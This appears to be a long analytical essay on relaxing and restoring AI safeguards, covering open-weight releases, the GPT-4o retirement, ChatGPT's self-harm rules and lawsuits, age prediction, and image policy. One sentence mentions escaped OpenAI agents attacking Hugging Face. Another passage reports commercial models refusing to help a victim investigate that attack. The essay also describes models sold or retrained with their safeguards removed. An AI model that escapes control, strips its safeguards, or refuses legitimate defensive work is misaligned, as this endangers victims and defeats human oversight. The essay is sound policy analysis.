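A change that is harder to undo isn't necessarily more harmful. Publishing a model that can only write short poems is permanent but harmless. Removing a filter may contribute to a death even if the company restores it within an hour.

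A contract can leave a company unable to restore a safeguard on its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 under which government agencies must prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing mission systems. Agencies have good reason to want this, since a model that changes mid-operation could be dangerous. But a company that relaxes a safeguard for an agency, for instance under a military contract, may then need the agency's consent to restore it.

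Companies can write an exception into their promises beforehand. In its schedule for retiring API models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

How long leaked information stays dangerous depends on whether potential victims can adapt. A stolen password is useless once its owner changes it, and an exploit loses value as users install the patch. Instructions for making a new pathogen stay dangerous because people have no comparable way to protect themselves.

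### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a way to measure the value of reversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much it is worth intact. Preservation has extra value if people will learn more in the meantime, because it leaves both options open and development is permanent.

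Suppose a relaxation brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it also does harm worth 80 in each period, and the company will know after the first period whether it does. Until then, the expected value per period is 10 − (0.1 × 80) = 2. The company has three choices:

| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then relax only if it is harmless | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
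| Relax reversibly, and restore the safeguard if it is harmful | 2 | 9 | 11 |

A company that checked only whether the benefits exceeded the expected harm would relax irreversibly and get 4, when waiting would have given it 9. Being able to reverse the relaxation raises the value from 4 to 11, so the company should be willing to spend up to 7 on a tested rollback.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something. If it learns nothing in the first period, waiting is worth 0 + 2 = 2, less than the 4 from relaxing irreversibly at once. The OECD therefore lists a chance to gather new information as a condition for this kind of value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

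A company may not find out in time that a relaxation is harmful. Let q be the probability that, if the relaxation is harmful, the company discovers this by the end of the first period. Waiting is then worth 2 + 7q, and relaxing reversibly is worth 4 + 7q. Waiting beats an irreversible relaxation only when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. When q is zero, the reversible relaxation is worth 4, the same as the irreversible one, because the company doesn't discover the harm and so has no reason to roll back.

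*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is how much learning adds to the value of waiting (9 − 2 = 7 in the example). The second, which a company needs when deciding whether to wait, is how much better waiting is than going ahead irreversibly (9 − 4 = 5).

The example assumes that the company will learn the truth whatever it does. But for many AI safeguards, nobody can find the problem until people use the relaxed version. A small pilot solves this even if its effects are permanent. If the company irreversibly relaxes the safeguard for 1% of users and learns the truth from them, the total is (0.01 × 4) + (0.99 × 9) = 8.95, almost as much as if it could learn the truth just by waiting.

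The value of 11 also depends on the harm stopping when the company restores the safeguard. It might not stop if a criminal group had learned a reusable technique during the relaxation. If the harm continued at 80 per period after the rollback, restoring the safeguard would prevent none of it, and the relaxation would be worth 4 again.

### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case because the developer can't keep a pilot small or roll back the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. The company could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

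A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Users can also switch off any separate filter. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. Some users weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on harmless data.

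Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set stricter limits before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model on their own servers. In terms of the two-period example, anything the developer learns after publication comes too late to change the decision, so it has to learn before publishing.

A company can offer a model on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, but published the weights after only eleven days. That is long enough to notice that a chatbot flatters everyone, but probably too short to learn what patient misusers will do, since they may prefer to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

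Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that users can't unlock it later. In some experiments reviewed by Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though one attempt with gpt-oss didn't work. Filtering may be less suitable for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

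### Models sold without safeguards

People can buy a model with its safeguards already removed. On 31 August 2026, the startup Abliteration launched one based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. Wright reports that Abliteration advertises it for offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse. It still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, but Abliteration chose those limits, and another seller could drop them.

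The November framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai co-wrote, says that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. A business that sells ready-made access to an unrestricted model removes much of this barrier.

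*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models hasn't happened yet, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the models released so far, but much weaker evidence about the next ones, because the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

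### The case for openness

Open weights have large benefits, some of which come from the same lack of central control. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study a model's internals, which API access often doesn't allow. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it, and smaller firms can compete without training a model from scratch.

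After OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first gave the evidence to commercial models, which refused to help investigate because it contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events without sending any to an outside AI company. One incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. But the safeguards obstructed the victim during an emergency, and a verification programme would have helped only if the victim had already joined it.

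Permanence can also protect users, because no company can take a downloaded model away from them or change it overnight.

### Whom withholding weights delays

Commey tries to weigh these benefits against the risks in a mathematical model. Keeping an AI model's weights private delays only the people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Well-funded attackers may steal a comparable model or use a foreign one, while volunteers who maintain open-source software may have to wait.

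The model assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). If the published model has usefulness q to a group, then publishing it adds on average

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps the defenders more. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so they gain almost its full usefulness when it is published, and withholding it mainly stops them.

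Commey compares four policies, first with the baseline numbers and then in 2,048 scenarios with different ones. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and higher is better:

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Scenarios in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
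| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, so they improve the result even though experts can remove them. A business like Abliteration's would lower that figure by removing the safeguards for its customers.

Commey chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, so the percentages aren't probabilities. Widening the ranges of those numbers raises the share of scenarios in which controlled access does best from 18.3% to 32.3%. The permanent loss from publishing is also an assumption, set at 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. If it were 0.73, controlled access would do about as well in the baseline as publishing immediately with safeguards.

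The model also leaves out the benefit of waiting that Arrow and Fisher identified, because the company commits to a policy at the start and never learns anything that would change its mind. If it could learn during the private period and cancel publication, waiting would look better. Commey partly makes up for this by advising companies to state what evidence would reopen a release decision.

The model can also estimate how often a head start for defenders would work. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working for a typical defender. A longer head start barely helps, because the attackers usually finish first.

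### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users can also make a reversal difficult even when the company still controls everything. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no notice period. Many complained that the new model was colder. The next day Sam Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal and, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work.

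*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice itself. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the protesters cared but not how many users felt the same way.

OpenAI prepared the second withdrawal more carefully, giving later models a warmer style that users could adjust. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, that would be 500,000 people. Protesters argued that the figure was a poor measure of demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and the system often switched paying users to GPT-5.

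The protest was larger this time. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Users may have understood plenty of notice to mean more than fifteen days. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement anyway, and it plans to shut down the last dated GPT-4o text versions in the API on 14 January 2027.

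The six-month delay may have made users less safe. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said it had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use and better replacements. GPT-4o's retirement is therefore better evidence of the downsides of withdrawing a model than of how well a safety reversal works.

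From September 2025, OpenAI also tried the narrower measure of letting ChatGPT pass a sensitive conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This protected some users without taking the model from everyone, but it caused another protest. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 21% opposed this or other changes to the model's behaviour.

VentureBeat reported that one OpenAI researcher regarded the movement to keep GPT-4o as evidence that the model was unsafe, because it had shaped its users' behaviour in ways that led them to resist its retirement. That may be true of some users, but it would be a mistake to assume it of all of them, since people also protest when they lose a tool that helps them. If a company treats every complaint as a sign of the model's influence, it can't learn from any of them.

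Some supporters asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. A coalition argued in July 2026 that this would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. None of those ratings covers flattery or emotional dependence. If the harm alleged in the lawsuits is real, publishing the weights would make it impossible to withdraw the model from the people most at risk.

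The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, is much easier to grant. Anthropic made a similar promise in November 2025 for all its publicly released models. A company that keeps a private copy can still restore the model or publish it later.

### When competitors make the same change

Restoring a safeguard is less useful if competitors have copied the decision to relax it. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a company's loosened model, and 900 of them would switch to a rival with the same rules if the safeguard returned. Restoring it would stop at most 100 of them, while all the company's honest users would face the old refusals again. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others to restore their safeguards first.

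This argument is weaker for accidental harm. If a chatbot gives its own users bad advice about sleeping pills, restoring the safeguard protects the users who stay, whatever a rival's chatbot says. OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to act before restoring the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 or limiting what teenagers could learn about weapons in November 2026.

Companies could agree to reverse a relaxation together, but this carries a legal risk. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, September 2026) describes a proposed class action in which four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The case, then at an early stage, concerns the pace of development rather than safeguards, but it could still make lawyers nervous about a joint decision to restrict products. A law that required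 the same safeguard of every company would make an agreement unnecessary.

A rival that runs its model on its own servers can also restore its safeguards, or a government can order it to. But neither can withdraw an open-weight model once others have copies. US chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained, and Chinese rules for public AI services can't recall copies held abroad. If such a model offers the same dangerous help, a company can still restore its own safeguard, but anyone with a copy of the open-weight model can keep getting that help.

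## Looser rules for adults in ChatGPT

Between 2022 and early 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom to talk about suicide, self-harm and sex. It tightened some of its rules after a teenager's parents sued, and six weeks later it promised to relax them for adults. To keep that promise, OpenAI had to tell adults from teenagers, which it now does for every consumer account, mostly by guessing the user's age.

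### From refusing to staying in the conversation

TIME reports that in July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse, with a line such as "I can't answer that", when a user brought up self-harm. In May 2024 the company replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It published a major revision on 12 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, quote the relevant passages in their *First Amended Complaint*:

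| Date | What ChatGPT should do when a user raises suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse |
| May 2024 | Let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation, without encouraging or enabling self-harm |
| February 2025 | Much the same, with more detail on showing empathy, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

The 2024 change clearly relaxed a safeguard, because it let ChatGPT discuss a subject it had been supposed to refuse. The February revision is harder to classify. The Raines say it moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. But the document still banned encouraging or enabling self-harm, and it listed self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do by simply following orders.

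OpenAI and the Raines give different reasons for the February revision. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) cited customisation, transparency and the freedom to explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", and said that guardrails against real harm would remain. The Raines say OpenAI wanted to keep people talking to ChatGPT. The wording of the rules fits either motive.

There is a reasonable case for the 2024 approach, because someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die and gets "I can't answer that" may close the app and tell nobody else. But telling ChatGPT not to end conversations with vulnerable users also makes those conversations longer, and OpenAI has since acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can break down in long conversations.

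According to the complaint, a group of clinicians proposed in September 2025 that as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should say that it isn't human and can't give the support the user needs, and direct them to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. This would give the user more help than a bare refusal without making the chatbot their counsellor.

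### The Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to help write a note. They also allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and they attribute the increase to the February revision.

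The dates support only part of this argument. According to the *First Amended Complaint* itself, ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January. The February revision therefore can't explain how those discussions began, though the 2024 change might. A boy whose condition was getting worse might also have written more messages whatever the rules were.

Both versions of the Model Spec also barred ChatGPT from enabling self-harm, so much of what the Raines allege would have broken OpenAI's written rules. The Raines argue that the ban was unworkable once ChatGPT also had to keep the conversation going. That is plausible, but the Model Spec describes only how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave. To test the claim, a court would need to know when OpenAI trained the new rules into the model and how its answers changed afterwards. The Raines say that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health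 crises after May 2024, but they make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have no direct knowledge of it.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy that ChatGPT did not cause. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

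The referrals don't rule out the harmful answers, because one conversation can contain both a helpline number and a dangerous answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the family counts more than 200 discussions of methods, and that count and the count of referrals could both be correct. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question of cause either, because a chatbot can make an existing danger worse. Safeguards for people in crisis are meant for users who already have such thoughts.

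The court rulings reported so far are procedural. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and pause them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the cases share questions of law and fact, which is a reason to handle them together but doesn't indicate who is right. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

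The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits as of 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. None of the reported rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death or became less safe because of the rule changes. TIME notes that the Raines' lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

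### Tighter rules, then a promise to relax them

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines' lawsuit sought damages, mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to any conversation about suicide methods.

On 2 September 2025, days after the family sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day programme of changes. When a conversation showed acute distress, ChatGPT would switch to slower "reasoning" models, which OpenAI said applied its safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls that month. It also retrained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It didn't bring back the flat refusal or agree to end every conversation about methods.

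On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax the restrictions in most cases. Users who wanted a more human personality, closer to GPT-4o's, would get one within weeks, and verified adults would get access to erotica in December.

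The Raines reject this history and say that OpenAI had never made ChatGPT restrictive. Altman's post omits that OpenAI loosened its self-harm rules in 2024, and the Raines give little weight to the changes of September 2025.

OpenAI also needed stronger evidence to bring back GPT-4o's manner than to make an ordinary change of style. It had withdrawn one update to that model for flattering users, and Adam had used GPT-4o. Yet the announcement surprised even OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and it came only hours after the company had introduced an expert council on wellbeing.

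### The evidence behind "mitigated"

OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October, 13 days after Altman's post, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
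| Automated test score, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to a January 2026 news report on LexisNexis, so the 0.15% in the first row amounts to 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its method will produce some false positives, so the true number could be quite different.

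The 65% fall is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish a starting rate. The share of substandard answers in these conversations could have fallen from 5% to 1.75%, for example, or from 40% to 14%.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall would probably still score much higher than the older one on these tests. For the same reason, as OpenAI points out, the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

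The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 answers themselves. They found that the new model had improved but still gave roughly half as many undesired answers about self-harm as GPT-4o on these difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 91% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's own definition of a good answer.

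OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. This result addresses the weakness OpenAI admitted after the lawsuit and is perhaps the most encouraging of the set.

But OpenAI didn't publish everything a reader would need to judge a relaxation. It gave one estimate of how many users were in distress, with no earlier figures, so readers couldn't tell whether the number had risen after the rule changes of 2024 and 2025. It also warned that later figures might not be comparable, which limits the estimate's use as a baseline. The estimate didn't separate adults from teenagers, although OpenAI planned to relax the rules only for adults.

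The figures also cover only ChatGPT's answers, not their effects on users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that experts had warned that chatbots can foster dependency and reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental illness.

OpenAI had tested the updated GPT-5 with its new restrictions in place. The results support the claim that this model handled distress better than earlier ones, but they are weak evidence that a version with a more human personality, or one that wrote erotica, would do the same. OpenAI needed to run the same tests on the relaxed version before promising to release it.

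### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. It covers people who never applied, unlike the verification programmes for security professionals. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

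If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or if the user's age is unclear, ChatGPT applies the under-18 rules. These reduce exposure to gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, extreme dieting advice, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult placed under these rules by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

OpenAI published no error rate with the announcement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that none is foolproof. The Next Web, citing the *Financial Times*, put the error at about 10% of users, which may be a different measure or a later result. With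 around 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, a 12% error would put about 12 million of them under the adult rules.

The opposite error, classifying adults as minors, gets less attention. Suppose ChatGPT has 700 million adult users a week and the system wrongly classifies 5% of them (an invented figure) as minors. That would put 35 million adults under the teen rules, alongside 88 million correctly identified minors, so more than a quarter of the people under those rules would be adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then misclassify more adults.

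An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some answers until they send a selfie. That is a minor nuisance for many people, but a novelist who doesn't want to give a company her photograph may not get ChatGPT's help with a violent scene. When ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult, it removes protections that might matter a great deal if the teenager is in distress.

That second mistake matters more the further the adult rules depart from the rules for minors. If both groups get nearly the same answers, a misclassified 14-year-old loses little protection, but if adults also get erotica, the mistake exposes the child to it. In the threshold rule, C_miss rises with every freedom that OpenAI gives only to adults, so a predictor that was good enough in January 2026 could be far too inaccurate for an adult mode.

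OpenAI could reduce this problem by requiring everyone who wants erotica to prove their age. The 12% error would matter much less, because a teenager the predictor mistook for an adult would still have to pass the check. Altman promised erotica for "verified" adults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says that ChatGPT's app code included a planned age check. But The Next Web describes a plan that relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks. OpenAI never launched either design.

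### Erotica for verified adults

On paper, OpenAI had already allowed some erotica. The February 2025 Model Spec permitted it in appropriate contexts, as part of what the company called a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. Altman's October promise was supposed to bring it to ChatGPT users, but the date kept slipping:

| Date | What happened |
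|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Altman promises erotica for December |
| December 2025 | Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, expects it in the first quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposes the plan, and the company says it will go ahead |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones it again, citing work that matters to more users |
| 25 March 2026 | The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI has shelved it indefinitely |
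| September 2026 | It still has no launch date |

Critics at first worried mainly about children. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age filters. Altman replied that erotica was just one example of more freedom for adults, and that for teenagers the company would continue to put safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

The wellbeing council's eight members shared the concern about minors, but they also warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Better age checks wouldn't resolve this concern, because adults can become dependent too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI staff raised similar worries about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships.

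OpenAI also had technical problems. It planned to offer erotica only as text, not as images, voice or video, but models trained on data that included sexual content also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for what The Next Web quotes as a "relatively small upside".

OpenAI now says it wants long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. According to The Decoder, staff have discussed dropping the project. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that people who ask ChatGPT for erotic material still run into restrictions, 19 months after the Model Spec allowed some of it. Loosening a written rule can evidently change little for users, even after a long time.

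Stopping before launch was much easier than withdrawing a feature that people had come to rely on, as OpenAI had found with GPT-4o. OpenAI could also have avoided the embarrassment by consulting the council and measuring the age predictor's errors before Altman named a launch month. It has not published what research results would justify a launch or end the project, so it can leave adults waiting indefinitely or revive the plan when it needs the revenue.

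### ChatGPT for Teens

While the adult plan stalled, OpenAI kept adding protections for minors. It had added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes the intended approach to teenagers as "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults".

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to users who register as 13 to 17 or whom the age predictor identifies as minors. Pandey reports in *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards Amid Legal Pressure* that much of it already existed, including the limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and graphic sexual content. The teen version also reminds users more often to take breaks, has no voice mode and is not supposed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Parents who link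 their accounts can get alerts about some dangerous conversations after human moderators review them.

Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the launch proved OpenAI could switch off harmful features and had chosen to leave them on for adults. This is a fair criticism of some features. Few adults would lose anything useful if ChatGPT stopped implying that it had feelings for them, and a lonely 40-year-old may need that protection as much as a teenager. But removing voice mode would hurt adults who can't easily type. OpenAI could offer adults each protection separately. It took a step toward this in February 2026, when it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to notify if they seemed to need support.

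Guessing a user's age correctly isn't enough, because a 15-year-old placed under the teen rules gets little protection if ChatGPT doesn't follow them. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that some of the promised guardrails didn't work, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The group reported failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Because the tests looked for failures, they can't show how often ordinary teenagers encounter them.

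Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by restricting Claude to adults. It doesn't need to design a version for teenagers, but it still has to keep them out.

### The limits on weapons and violence

OpenAI announced its next restrictions on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they showed no sign of violent intent. The age predictor would also keep checking for new signals and could move an existing user to the teen version, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). An adult who has used ChatGPT normally for a year could therefore be asked for a selfie to confirm their age.

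Other parts of the announcement tightened the rules for adults as well. ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, and would no longer reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons. OpenAI said these limits applied "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027. The number of referrals depends partly on how hard the company looks, so the report would be more useful if it gave the share of referrals that turned out to be justified.

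### What age sorting has changed for adults

So far, sorting users by age has mainly produced tighter rules for teenagers. OpenAI hasn't released erotica, the largest freedom it promised only to adults. Adults did get a warmer, adjustable style in later models, but Altman's announcement hadn't made that depend on age checks. They also face new limits on discussing mass attacks and some risk of being misclassified as children.

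Age sorting has probably still protected adults from some restrictions. Without it, OpenAI would have had to choose in October between refusing to explain a hunting rifle to a licensed adult and continuing to explain it to a 14-year-old. Separate rules for adults and teenagers let it restrict only the teenager. Adults kept a freedom they already had, which is worth something but is much less than Altman promised.

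OpenAI's next attempt at an adult mode would be easier to assess if the company first published how often it mistakes minors for adults, how often it mistakes adults for minors, and how many adult users show signs of distress. It could then start by giving the looser version to a random half of the verified adults who ask for it and comparing them with the rest.

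## Looser rules for image generation at OpenAI and xAI

A generated image can harm someone who has never used the product, such as a woman whose holiday photo a stranger alters, whereas the erotic chats that OpenAI promised to adults would mainly have affected the adults who asked for them. During 2025, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, both gave users more freedom to make pictures of real people. By early January 2026, Grok was publishing roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

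### OpenAI's image rules of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It could make pictures that looked like photographs and alter photos that users uploaded. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models had filters meant to prevent any image of a public figure. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new system blocked particular kinds of image instead:

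| Subject | Allowed | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Realistic images, including satire | Erotic or hateful images, and any image of someone who has opted out |
| Hateful symbols | Critical, educational or neutral uses | Extremist propaganda |
| Violence | Artistic and fictional scenes | Some graphic, realistic scenes |
| Children | New images that follow all the other rules | Edits of realistic photos of children, and realistic images of public figures under 18 |

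While OpenAI loosened other rules, it began refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist and kept extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argued that employees of an AI lab shouldn't decide what people may create, because users find good uses that nobody at the lab imagined. Jang also thought that companies overlook the losses from refusing, since nobody sees the jokes and drawings that people never get to make. Some of the old refusals were also insulting. ChatGPT had declined to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. OpenAI still chose to "play it safe" for minors.

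Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI had once pushed San Francisco's cultural values on the whole world, and was reassured to see the company relax its rules.

The opt-out is the weakest part of the policy because people have to know it exists to use it. Jang explained that OpenAI didn't want to judge who was important enough to count as a public figure, so it let anyone the model could depict ask to be left out. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians had either decided against opting out or hadn't heard of the option.

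The list is even less useful to a private person. The model can draw a president from a name alone, but it needs an uploaded photo to draw a schoolteacher. To apply her opt-out, OpenAI would have to collect the faces of everyone on the list, people who wanted to be left alone, and compare every upload with them. Her protection therefore depends mainly on how well OpenAI blocks sexual and abusive images.

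### What OpenAI measured before launch

OpenAI hired outside testers to attack the system, turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, and ran a second test meant to resemble real use. It tried each with its filters alone and then with the chat model's own refusals added:

| Test | Rule-breaking output | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
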